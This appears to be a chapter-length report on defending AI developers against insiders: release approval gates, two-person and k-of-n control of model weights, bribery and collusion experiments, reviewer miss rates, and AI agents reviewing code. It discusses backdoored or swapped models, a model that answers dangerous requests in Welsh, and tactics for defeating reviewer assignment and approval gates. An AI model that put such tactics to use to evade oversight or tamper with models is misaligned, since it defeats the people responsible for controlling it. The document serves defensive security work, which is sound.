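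Comparing the model's answers to test questions with saved answers is a poor way to confirm that it came from the approved training run. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the same weights can give different answers on different types or numbers of processors, or when a machine handles a different number of requests at once. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that software that removes some of this variation slowed output by about 61.5% at first and by about 34% later. Even identical answers wouldn't rule out that someone had swapped in a backdoored copy of the model.

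An insider can also pass the hash check by serving a model that the lab approved and later withdrew because of a dangerous flaw. The lab therefore has to remove a withdrawn model's hash from the approved list and require two people to restore it.

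## Approval gates for releasing a model and reaching its weights

A production machine that checks hashes will serve any model the lab has approved, so the lab still has to control how models get approved. It does this with an approval gate, a point in the pipeline that work cannot pass until it meets specified conditions and named people have approved it. The promotion gate, which controls release to production, is the lab's last chance to stop a harmful model before anyone uses it. The lab also needs a gate on access to the weights, because someone who can copy them can do harm without releasing anything.

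### The promotion gate

In the twelve-person lab, the head of research approves releases. Without further rules, she could approve a model only because a colleague told her it was ready. The lab therefore writes down who takes each step and what that person must examine first.

| Step | Who takes it | What they must examine |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | a researcher | the run's signed record; the changes since the last release; the intended users |
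| Check the origin | an infrastructure engineer who didn't launch the run | the approved data list, code and settings; every interruption and login |
| Evaluate | the evaluator | the model itself, with the system prompt and filters that users will get |
| Approve | the head of research | the full test results, including failures and the evaluator's objections |

Nobody may perform more than one step for the same model. The evaluator loads the weights by their hash, because otherwise a researcher could give her a safer checkpoint than the one being released. She also picks some of her test questions after the weights are final, because researchers who know all the questions can train the model to pass them, even unintentionally. The head of research reads the results in the evaluator's own words, since a summary by the researcher who proposed the release might leave out a failure.

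The evaluator's approval covers the hash of the weights, the system prompt, the filter settings and the people who will receive the model, all together. The gate's software logs who took each step, when, what evidence they opened and what reasons they gave. It also logs refusals, because otherwise a researcher whose model failed could quietly resubmit it to a more lenient evaluator.

An approval lapses if anyone changes part of the bundle, or if the lab hasn't released the model within 30 days. It also lapses if the evidence behind it turns out to be wrong, for instance because the lab finds poisoned pages in the training data or learns that a thief was using an approver's account. Anyone listed in the table may cancel an approval alone, but reinstating it requires repeating the whole gate. A saboteur could delay releases by repeatedly cancelling approvals, though the log would show who cancelled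 them.

### One model, from candidate to full release

The lab keeps a model registry, a database that lists each trained model with its hash, provenance record and status. When the training run for Assistant 7 ends, the launch system adds the model as a candidate. Nobody can add a model by hand, and production machines will not load candidates.

A researcher first proposes releasing the model to the lab's own staff. The lab treats this as a real release because staff will use the model to write training code and examples, so a backdoored model could help corrupt its successor. The evaluator runs a shorter set of tests. The approval covers twelve named accounts and does not let the model change anything on the production path.

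Developers have reason to use a new model internally before they finish testing it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a goal under which the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, allow a temporary internal deployment before an alignment audit was complete. Staff then had to finish the audit and seek a second approval "within a reasonable period of time". Anthropic retired the goal in October 2026 while it reconsidered its alignment goals. The second approval is a useful safeguard, but it would be stronger if internal access ended automatically on a fixed date.

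During the full evaluation, the lab's evaluator finds that Assistant 7 answers some dangerous requests in Welsh that it refuses in English. The researchers train it further, which gives it new weights and a new hash. The registry lists the result as a new candidate, Assistant 7.1, and none of the earlier approvals apply to it. Assistant 7.1 goes back through the gate and passes.

The head of research approves a limited release to 1% of users for two weeks. This is a good way to find common faults while few people are exposed to them, but it is a poor way to find a backdoor. Suppose those users send 10,000 requests a day and the trigger appears in one request in a million. The chance that the trigger appears at all in two weeks is

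1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

and someone would still have to notice the model's odd answer.

Full release needs a new approval because the audience is part of the bundle. Before that approval, the evaluator and the head of research review complaints and filter logs from the two weeks. If the product engineer has changed the system prompt in the meantime, the evaluator repeats the tests with the new prompt.

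If Assistant 7.1 malfunctions after release, the engineer on duty may roll back to the previous version alone, as long as that version is still on the approved list. Waiting for a colleague would leave users with the faulty model, and the earlier bundle has already passed the gate. The engineer must restore the whole bundle, since nobody has tested the old weights with the new prompt. A colleague reviews the rollback the next working day. Going back further requires two people, because attackers may have learned to exploit flaws in older versions.

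When a release fixes a dangerous flaw, the lab should withdraw the previous version immediately, so that an insider can't undo the fix by rolling back. The engineer on duty may then have no safe version to return to, so they should have permission to switch the model off.

### Who the evaluators answer to

The evaluator should report to someone who doesn't gain from an early release, such as a member of the lab's board. The head of research runs the team that made the model and probably wants to release it. As the evaluator's manager, the head of research could influence the evaluation without asking for false results, by shortening the testing period, keeping the evaluator busy with other work, or calling her obstructive in her annual review.

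US bank regulators have worked out this kind of independence in detail. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much an investment is worth, and a bad model can cost them a lot of money. For 15 years, the main reference was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

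The Federal Reserve and OCC guidance centres on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. This depends on their incentives, competence and influence. Staff who validate a model should generally have no responsibility for developing or using it and no stake in whether it passes. Complaints from a model's users can't replace validation, because users are less likely to question a result that favours them. Validators also need explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate findings, and they should report to a manager senior enough to get problems fixed.

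The regulators suggested looking for this influence in cases where validation led a bank to change a model or how it used one. A model developer could use the same test. If its evaluation team has not delayed or changed a release in three years, either every model was good enough to release as planned or the developer is ignoring the team's findings.

Much of the 2011 guidance resembles a promotion gate. Control staff could restrict a model's use or grant temporary exceptions to normal validation, subject to safeguards such as a deadline for finishing validation and limits on use in the meantime. A bank's inventory of models, much like a model registry, recorded restrictions, exceptions, the people responsible and how long each model should remain valid. Internal auditors checked that validators had done their job, and any auditor who helped validate models could not help assess the overall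 system.

The regulators let developers do some of the validation work, accepting that they might be the best people for it, as long as an independent party reviewed that work critically and did further checks. This arrangement would suit a small lab, where the researchers often know best where a model is likely to fail.

On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new version keeps the principle of effective challenge and the warning about conflicting incentives between development and validation teams. But the quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Under the guidance, which is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for not complying.

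SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the Federal Reserve calls novel and rapidly evolving, so the guidance doesn't cover language models. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agreed that the old rules fitted such models badly, but said that removing them without a replacement carried a risk.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may give people approval authority at "meaningful lifecycle gates", but the framework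 creates no enforceable requirements.

Bank regulators worried mostly about honest mistakes and misuse of a model's results. A rigorous test can expose an honest mistake whoever the tester works for, so the 2026 emphasis on rigour makes sense for banks. A developer worried about insiders has more reason to keep the 2011 emphasis on independence, because a manager who wants to hide a fault can steer even a rigorous tester away from it.

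### Access to the weights

Engineers occasionally need direct access to the weights, for example to repair a checkpoint. If that access is permanent, anyone who steals one engineer's account can copy the weights at any time. It is safer to give nobody permanent access and have each engineer request it when needed.

Suppose Assistant 7.1 gives strange answers after the lab converts its weights to save memory. An infrastructure engineer asks for two hours of read access to the original and converted files and gives the reason. He confirms the request with a physical security key, a small device he must have with him, so a stolen password isn't enough. A colleague checks that the conversion is causing the trouble and approves the request. The system then grants access to those files only, logs what he does with them and ends the access after two hours.

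If he needs this access for two hours a month, a thief who takes over his account will find it already granted only about 0.3% of the time. Otherwise, the thief must deceive a colleague into granting it. The arrangement also makes monitoring easier, because any access without a current grant is suspicious.

The lab should grant read and write access separately, because an engineer who only needs to compare two files does not need the ability to change the model. Repairing a checkpoint does require write access. The repaired checkpoint has a new hash, so a second person should compare it with the original before any run resumes from it.

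Better still, engineers would rarely need access. The lab could write a program that compares the two files and reports the differences without showing anyone the weights. Anthropic (2026) records in the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy that in October 2024 it planned to give researchers tools that work "without direct access to model weights".

### When two approvals are too few

Two-person control is the simplest useful case of k-of-n approval, in which an operation goes through when any k of n authorised people agree. Suppose n people can approve an operation, and each has a probability p of being an insider during a year, counting stolen accounts. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least k of them are insiders is

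Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The table uses five approvers and a 1% chance for each. It also shows how often too few approvers would be available if each could be reached 80% of the time.

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough approvers are insiders | Chance that too few can be reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 in 20 | 0.03% |
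| 2 of 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | 26% |

Requiring a third approval makes a successful conspiracy about a hundred times less likely, but delays work more often. Authorising more people to approve reduces the delays but weakens the control. With 20 approvers, the chance that at least two are insiders is 1.7%, about 17 times as high as with five. A developer that lets any engineer approve any other engineer's request may therefore have much weaker protection than it thinks.

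The true risks are probably higher than these figures, because the chances are not independent. One phishing campaign can catch several engineers, and two people with the same manager can come under the same pressure. A third approver from another department adds more protection than one from the same team.

Two approvals seem enough for work the lab can undo, such as a limited release or a checkpoint repair. The lab might require three for copying weights to an outside company, since it can't get them back. It might also require three for changing the list of approvers, because whoever controls that list can pass every other gate.

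An administrator of the approval software could change it to accept fewer approvals. To prevent this, the lab can use secret sharing to divide the key that signs approvals among the approvers. To let any two of them recover the key, the lab turns the key into a number and draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at that height. Each approver receives a different point on the line, and any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One approver alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. To require three approvers, the lab uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

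The approvers still have to combine their shares of the signing key on some machine, and its administrator could copy the key. Threshold signatures avoid this by letting each approver compute part of a signature, so the whole key never exists in one place. In either case, the production machines must reject anything without a valid signature.

### What developers and standards have published

Anthropic has published a series of dated commitments on two-person control. In July 2023, its *Frontier Model Security* called for two-party control over every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody would have persistent access to critical production systems. Staff would instead ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic thought even new AI companies without large resources could do this.

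Anthropic also wrote that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical to building software and then deploying it". This description is fair for storing and serving the finished files, but less so for training.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) describes the security measures Anthropic introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time. The access then expires automatically. Anthropic said it still had to reduce exceptions to its controls.

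The 2023 proposal covered every system used to make and serve a model, whereas the 2025 measure covered access to the weights, and Anthropic presented it as protection against theft. Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the standard, defining them as people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Two-party control should still make it harder for such a person to act alone, but Anthropic did not claim to be secure against them.

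Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy now requires the company's security to protect against insider threats, and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. However, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry recommendations unilaterally, and it lists its own plans separately.

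In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers the company chooses. This gives the reviewers some independence from the managers whose work they judge.

Most of the detail Anthropic has published is about controls against theft, and these may do little to stop someone who wants to change a model. For example, the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At an illustrative limit of one megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model. The limit wouldn't slow a saboteur who edits the weights in place, because they don't need to send anything out.

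| Control | Against copying the weights | Against altering them | Anthropic's published status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person's authorisation for access | protects against one stolen account | helps if it covers write access | in use, May 2025 |
| Limit on outbound data | slows the thief | no effect | early version in use, May 2025 |
| Extra reviews and signed changes in sensitive code repositories | makes it harder to weaken other controls | makes unreviewed changes harder | in use for some changes, May 2025 |
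| Check that answers come from a particular set of weights | no effect | can reveal a swapped model | prototype, October 2026 |
| Central records searched for suspicious behaviour | may reveal theft | may reveal tampering | goal for January 2027 |

By October 2026, Anthropic was giving more attention to the alteration of models in its published goals. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) defines security as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. By July 2027, the company aims to harden its internal systems against attempts to compromise model weights and training. While building the prototype in the table, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless fault.

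These are Anthropic's own descriptions of its work, and they don't show what other developers do. The company also withholds parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, so it may have unpublished controls.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets much more demanding requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works across the industry. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND for security that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, supplements the NIST catalogue with 43 controls for AI developers. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, which developers must plan years ahead to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The task force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to.

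The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* describes storing weights in enclaves with a physical limit on how fast data can leave, so that a thief can't extract them even if other protections fail. It also calls for connections between sites to use two network encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's device shouldn't expose the traffic. The required physical security depends on whether a developer is guarding against only the theft of weights and keys or also against sabotage.

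A staff member who posts as luiscosio has described a related scheme called SenL, which labels each of a developer's assets by sensitivity, including weights, training data, test sets and deployment settings. The label determines who can get access, what the system logs and whether a two-person rule applies. The twelve-person lab could use such labels to require one approval for an experimental dataset, two for a production checkpoint and three for sending weights outside the lab.

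## When the second person does not stop the change

A second person can fail to stop a harmful change in four ways. The reviewer may be the author's accomplice. An honest reviewer may read the change carefully and miss the harm, or may approve it without reading it. Or the reviewer may object, but someone more powerful may overrule them.

Approval records show only that one person proposed a change and another approved it, so a developer can't tell from them whether the reviewer colluded, missed a fault or approved the change without reading it. These problems need different remedies, since training helps a reviewer who misses faults but won't stop one who is colluding.

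### How often each failure might let a change through

As an illustration, suppose a developer has 200 staff who can all propose and review changes, and each has a 0.001 probability of being malicious. The expected number of malicious insiders is 200 × 0.001, or 0.2.

If authors choose their reviewers, two malicious colleagues can approve each other's changes. The 200 staff form 19,900 pairs, and the chance that both people in a given pair are malicious is one in a million, so the expected number of malicious pairs is about 0.02. Treating every such pair as a threat assumes that malicious colleagues always find each other and want the same thing, which favors the attackers.

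If the system picks the reviewer at random, a malicious author has only a 0.001 chance of getting a malicious reviewer. The expected number of insiders who get an accomplice for any one change is then 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.0002.

Honest reviewers also let harmful changes through. If the expected number of malicious insiders is 0.2, each tries one well-hidden change, and reviewers miss 30% of such changes, the expected number that pass is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. If reviewers also approve one change in five without reading it, they miss 44%, and the expected number rises to 0.088.

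| How the change gets through | Calculation | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Accomplice, when authors choose reviewers | 19,900 × 0.000001 | 0.02 |
| Accomplice, when the system picks at random | 0.2 × 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Honest reviewer misses it | 0.2 × 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Honest reviewer misses it or doesn't read it | 0.2 × 0.44 | 0.088 |

On these numbers, missed faults outweigh collusion by three to one when authors choose their reviewers, and by 300 to one when they don't. A developer that already assigns reviewers at random should therefore work next on helping honest reviewers notice more faults.

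The relative risk of missed changes and malicious pairs depends on the size of the company. With N staff, a probability p that each is malicious and a miss rate m, the expected number of missed changes is Npm, and the expected number of malicious pairs is N(N − 1)p²/2. Missed changes therefore grow in proportion to the number of staff, while malicious pairs grow roughly with its square. At 2,000 staff, the model gives 0.6 missed changes but 2 malicious pairs, so a large company has more reason to stop authors from choosing their reviewers.

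Another assumption of the model is that one person being malicious makes it no more likely that a colleague is. But a foreign intelligence service that recruits one engineer may well recruit her friend too. If half of all malicious insiders came in pairs, we would expect 0.05 recruited pairs among the 200 staff, nearly as many as the missed changes. Assigning reviewers at random still helps a lot, because the friend would review only one in 199 of the engineer's changes.

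Requiring a second person helps less against a thief with many accounts. If a phishing campaign captures ten of 200 accounts, the thief has 45 pairs that could submit and approve a change. If reviewers are chosen at random, a change submitted from one stolen account goes to another stolen account 4.5% of the time.

### What pairs do when a deal would pay both of them

An honest reviewer may become dishonest if a colleague offers them a share of the profits. Economists have studied this with bribery games because many governments and companies rely on two-person control, also called the "four-eyes principle", to prevent corruption.

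Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, ran a bribery game with 192 participants in Munich. One player, the briber, could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could keep the money and do nothing, or pay 4 units to return the favour. Returning it earned the briber 16 units and cost outsiders 24. The outsiders were other participants or, in some sessions, the charity Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

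In Schikora's bribery experiment, 25% of possible deals succeeded when one official decided alone. When two officials decided jointly and each had a veto, 47% succeeded if each received the full bribe, and 42% if they had to split it. If the two had each agreed independently a quarter of the time, about 6% would have succeeded.

The veto failed because officials talked each other out of using it. The two officials first chose separately, then saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. When they initially disagreed about returning the favour, the deal still succeeded in 73% of cases with full bribes and 53% with split ones. Of the 132 chat statements Schikora sorted by content, more than half argued for a strategy that would bring in more money over the remaining rounds, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others.

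*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found groups more corrupt than individuals in China and Germany, although German women were less corrupt in groups. But *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) found that the principle significantly reduced corruption because it made bribers less certain of success. The benefit disappeared when the experimenters added a go-between who knew the lowest bribe the official would take.

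Communication may explain some of this disagreement. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, points out that Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch had two bribers decide without talking, and that bribes fell over repeated rounds. Horten then tested communication with 177 people. Without a chat, officials individually accepted 50% of bribes, and both accepted 25% of the time, as expected if they chose independently. With a 30-second chat, individuals accepted 52%, but both accepted 41% of the time. Talking made their choices agree more often without making either official noticeably more corrupt. This was a student's seminar paper, the participants earned snacks, and the harm to society was a torn sheet of paper, so the numbers deserve little weight. The mechanism matters more, because a second official adds protection only to the extent that the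 two decide independently.

A reviewer's job is closer to a task that pairs of people in Germany did in *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015). The first player privately rolled a die and reported the number. The second player saw the report, then privately rolled another die and reported that number. The pair earned money only if the reported numbers matched, and higher numbers paid more. Over 20 rounds, honest pairs would match 16.7% of the time on average, but the pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time. People who rolled both dice themselves reported matches 55% of the time.

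Weisel and Shalvi also paid some second players a fixed €1 whatever they reported. Matches fell to just over 40%, still more than twice the honest rate. So removing the second player's stake reduced lying a good deal, but many people still lied to benefit a partner. According to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, a later replication by Wouda and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect.

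These laboratory rates probably overstate how often a reviewer at a model developer would go along with sabotage. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 experimental treatments with 10,923 participants and found less joint lying in field studies than in laboratories, and less when the lies hurt third parties. An engineer who approves a backdoor risks a career and perhaps prison, while the players in Munich risked nothing. The experiments also can't show how many malicious insiders a company has, because the experimenters tempted every participant.

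These experiments are more useful as evidence against assuming that two people act independently. Leib and colleagues found that participants lied more when their partners lied, and that lying increased as a task went on. Engineers who review each other's work for years interact repeatedly over a longer period than any of these participants did. They usually exchange small favours, such as a quick approval before a deadline, which seem much more likely than a shared plot. But an insider can exploit a habit of quick approvals without recruiting anyone.

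### What honest code reviewers miss

Controlled studies of code review suggest that a 30% miss rate may be too low. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review code with a planted vulnerability. The code didn't check its input properly, a well-known mistake that is easy to fix. Most participants had at least three years' professional experience. Many missed the vulnerability at first but found it after the researchers warned them that there was one. Sixty participants (41%) couldn't find it even after the warning.

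In a later experiment, reported in *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues gave 150 people a change to review and asked some of them to concentrate on security. That request made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in the change.

Participants in an online study don't know the code and have little reason to care about it, so a lab's own engineers might do better. But the planted flaws were ordinary mistakes, and an insider would try to disguise a harmful change. Reviewing training code also requires different knowledge. Someone who can recognise an unchecked input may not realise that lowering the harm weight trains a model to help with dangerous requests.

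The easiest lesson for a model developer to apply is to ask each reviewer a direct question, such as "Could this change what the model learns, or how we test it?", and require a written sentence in reply. Spradlin and colleagues want reviewers to understand a change's details and implications, or to ask its author, because otherwise review becomes rubber-stamping. A blank or copied reply is evidence that the reviewer didn't try to understand the change, though even an original reply doesn't prove that they understood it.

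### When extra approvers reduce security

Adding a second reviewer because the first misses too much can backfire. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guards at nuclear facilities, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could make a facility less secure, for three reasons.

A backup may fail together with whatever it backs up, or cause a new failure. For example, each extra guard at a facility is another potential insider with a weapon and a pass. If each guard has a 0.1% chance of being malicious, the chance that a guard force includes at least one malicious guard is about 0.5% with five guards and about 5% with fifty.

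Sagan's second reason is shirking. A guard who knows others are watching may watch less carefully. The third is overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels safer takes more risks. A model developer might loosen its data checks because it trusts the release gate, while the evaluators assume the data team has already caught anything serious.

Sagan's warning about extra insiders is weaker for approvers than for armed guards. An approver whose only power is to refuse can delay a change but can't make one. If a lab requires a third approval on top of the existing two, a malicious third approver gives attackers no new way to make a harmful change. The warning does apply when a lab lets more people approve changes without requiring more approvals.

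Shirking carries over fully. Suppose one reviewer catches 70% of hidden faults. Two equally careful reviewers, working independently, would catch

1 − 0.3² = 91%

But if each relies on the other and catches only 45%, together they catch

1 − 0.55² ≈ 70%

and the lab has doubled the work for nothing. If they become any more careless, two reviewers are worse than one. Two careful reviewers may also miss the same faults because they have the same training and the same blind spots.

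The best reply to Sagan is therefore to keep extra approvers but make them independent. A lab can hide each reviewer's decision from the other until both have submitted one. It can also make one reviewer solely responsible for checking the effect on training data and the other for the effect on the safety tests, so that neither can assume the other has checked the same thing. To guard against overcompensation, the lab can judge each control by how well it works without the others.

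### Executives and administrators

A malicious executive doesn't need an accomplice if an honest subordinate will approve the change when told to. Suppose five of the 200 staff are executives, each malicious with the same probability of 0.001, and half of the approvers they pressure give in. The expected number of executives who get a harmful change through is 5 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.0025, which is about 12 times the figure for collusion with randomly assigned reviewers, even though executives are only one-fortieth of the staff.

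The pressure can look legitimate. In the twelve-person lab, the head of research could tell a researcher that the board has already agreed to a change, that a competitor will release first, or that the details are confidential, and each of these is sometimes true. If the researcher still refuses to approve the change, the head of research could give the review to someone more cooperative, call the model an experiment so that the production rules don't apply, or declare an emergency and use the override.

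Administrators have less authority but more direct ways to make a change. Spradlin and colleagues advise listing every way an administrator could make a change without review, such as reconfiguring the build system directly or logging in to its machine to run commands, and then trying to require a colleague's review for each one. They call this the most challenging part of securing an automated pipeline.

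Executives and administrators are most dangerous together. An executive who has no technical access can ask for a "temporary" exemption, and an administrator who means no harm can grant it in a minute.

### Making a second approval worth more

Experiments on staff rotation support assigning reviewers at random instead of letting people choose their own. Abbink, in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, found that re-pairing bribers and officials every round significantly reduced bribes and the harmful decisions that followed. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that bribed officials returned the favour less often to strangers than to regular partners. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation didn't reduce the share of firms offering bribes, but officials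 accepted fewer bribes.

Authors who choose their reviewers will probably choose friends, and friendship can bias a decision without any bribe. *Friend or foe?* describes an experiment in which evaluators favoured people they had social ties with when nobody could bribe them. Customs services have long dealt with corrupt inspectors. According to U4, an anti-corruption resource centre, the World Customs Organisation's members declared in 2003 that managers should separate functions, rotate assignments and allocate work at random.

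An insider can defeat random assignment if the system picks the reviewer before the change is final. He submits harmless changes until the system picks his accomplice, then edits that change to add the harmful part, and the accomplice approves it. If he submits 200 changes a year among 200 staff, he has a 63% chance of drawing the accomplice at least once. The system should therefore pick the reviewer only after the author has finished, and pick again after any substantial edit. He then has to show the harmful version to honest reviewers until the system picks his accomplice.

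The pool of qualified reviewers is also much smaller than the whole staff. If the twelve-person lab's four researchers review one another's training code and one of them is the author's accomplice, random assignment will pick the accomplice one time in three. A lab that small gains more from requiring an approver in a different role, who is less likely to share the author's manager, interests or social circle.

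**Reporting lines and pay.** Reviewers need to be as independent of the author's manager as the evaluator is, and they should not earn a bonus for releasing on time. Weisel and Shalvi's results with fixed payment suggest that removing such a bonus would help but would not be enough by itself.

**Protected refusal.** In Schikora's experiment, the objector's first "no" took effect only if he repeated it after seeing that his partner disagreed, and again after the chat. A lab can make the first refusal enough to stop a change. Ordinary review depends on discussion, and most objections concern honest errors that the author can fix. But if a reviewer marks a refusal as a security concern, the system should freeze the change and send it, with the objection attached, to a third person outside the team. Neither the author nor a manager should be able to withdraw the concern or bring in a new reviewer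 who can't see it.

A reviewer who refuses a change also needs protection afterwards, because a manager can punish the refusal months later in a performance review, when nobody will connect the two. The third person should keep a list of people who have raised concerns, and the board or an outside director should check what has happened to their pay and jobs.

A lab can estimate how often reviewers miss harmful changes by having someone submit some on purpose and counting how many the reviewers approve. If they approve 15 out of 50, the estimated miss rate is 30%, and the true rate is probably between about 19% and 44%. The tests also give reviewers a reason to read carefully, because harmful changes are otherwise so rare that a reviewer might never see one.

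The repository must block a planted test change from being merged even if someone approves it. The lab should also sign, date and seal a list of the tests in advance. Otherwise, an insider whose real attack fails can claim it was a test. Managers should use the results to improve review, not to rank people, or reviewers will reject everything that looks unusual.

Banerjee and Aarne propose something similar on a larger scale. They want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test developers' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison frontier models. Outsiders are more likely to try attacks that a lab's own staff wouldn't think of.

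Changes to the lab's review rules, including how the system picks reviewers, should need approval from two people, neither of whom reports to the other. It also helps to delay each rule change, for example by 48 hours, and notify all staff immediately. An executive and an obedient administrator then can't weaken a control and exploit the weakness before anyone notices.

Somebody still has to install the control system and hold its most powerful keys, and that person could use them to bypass it. Adding another approver above that person only moves the problem to the new approver. The lab can limit the risk by keeping those keys offline, dividing them among several people as it does the key that signs approvals, and sending a copy of the log to an outside company whose staff don't take instructions from any keyholder.

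**Outside audit.** Staff at every level depend on the company for their jobs, so a check on its top executives has to come partly from outside. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use confidential records to verify developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would examine training processes, decision records, internal use of models and public products, and would interview staff. To check the approval process, they could compare a sample of real changes with the written rule and ask reviewers in private whether anyone had pressed them to approve a change.

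Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, whereas at the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so for now an executive who controls what auditors see may be able to mislead them.

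Auditors can also become too close to the companies that pay them, as reviewers can to their colleagues. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. For example, a March finding that two-person review works should lapse if an administrator exempts a team from review in April.

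## AI agents as authors and reviewers of changes

Two-person review assumes that one person writes a change and another reads it. At leading developers, AI now writes most of the code, and its share has risen fast. In early 2026, Banerjee and Aarne cited company reports that AI generated 25–30% of new code at major technology companies. They also noted that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had said AI wrote all of his contributions in December 2025.

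People still have to review the code that agents write. Suppose each of the twelve-person lab's four researchers submits five changes a week, and a colleague spends half an hour reviewing each change. Each researcher then spends 2.5 hours a week on review. If agents let each researcher submit 25 changes, reviewing would take each of them 12.5 hours, unless they cut their reading time to six minutes per change. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, describe human verification as the bottleneck, particularly for teams that already review agents' work less thoroughly. Reviewers also don't seem to be more suspicious of agents' code. Huang (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found that agents' code was more redundant than human developers' code, yet reviewers reacted to it more neutrally or positively.

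Developers under this pressure will be tempted to let software approve some changes, so they need to know when an agent counts as a second person.

### How many people have agreed

SLSA distinguishes between trusted people, who must be human, and trusted robots. A trusted robot is automation that the organisation authorises to act in explicitly defined contexts, and whose identity and code no one can change alone. The organisation may give such a robot a standing exemption from review. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates the outside libraries a project uses, and programs that move code between repositories. The exemption waives the second approval, but it doesn't make the robot an approver, and two-person review still requires two humans.

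Most coding agents wouldn't qualify as trusted robots under SLSA's definition. Dependabot's code largely determines what it does, so protecting that code is enough. A coding agent's behaviour also depends on its model version, its system prompt, the files it reads and the request it receives. An engineer who can't change the agent's code can still tell it to weaken a safety filter. A developer that applies SLSA's definition to agents should therefore treat their instructions as part of their code.

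| Arrangement | Independent people |
|---|---|
| An engineer approves code from an agent she instructed | 1 |
| An engineer instructs one agent to write code and another to review it | 1 |
| An engineer's agent writes code, and an agent that another team controls reviews it | 1, plus a check she can't alter |
| An agent launches a run with its user's permissions | 1 |
| A colleague approves code from an engineer's agent | 2 |

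When an engineer approves her own agent's code, the repository may record two participants. If the agent opens the pull request from its own account, a rule against approving one's own pull requests won't stop her. The lab should list her as an author of the change and have the repository reject her approval. Some agents make changes without a person asking for each one, such as an agent that repairs failing tests every night. SLSA then requires two human reviewers, because the author isn't a trusted person.

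AI agents already review AI-written code on a large scale. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 AI-written pull requests that received an AI review. In 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. The study counted only AI reviews, so people may have reviewed these pull requests too. Using a different product for the review doesn't by itself involve a second person, because one engineer can run both products.

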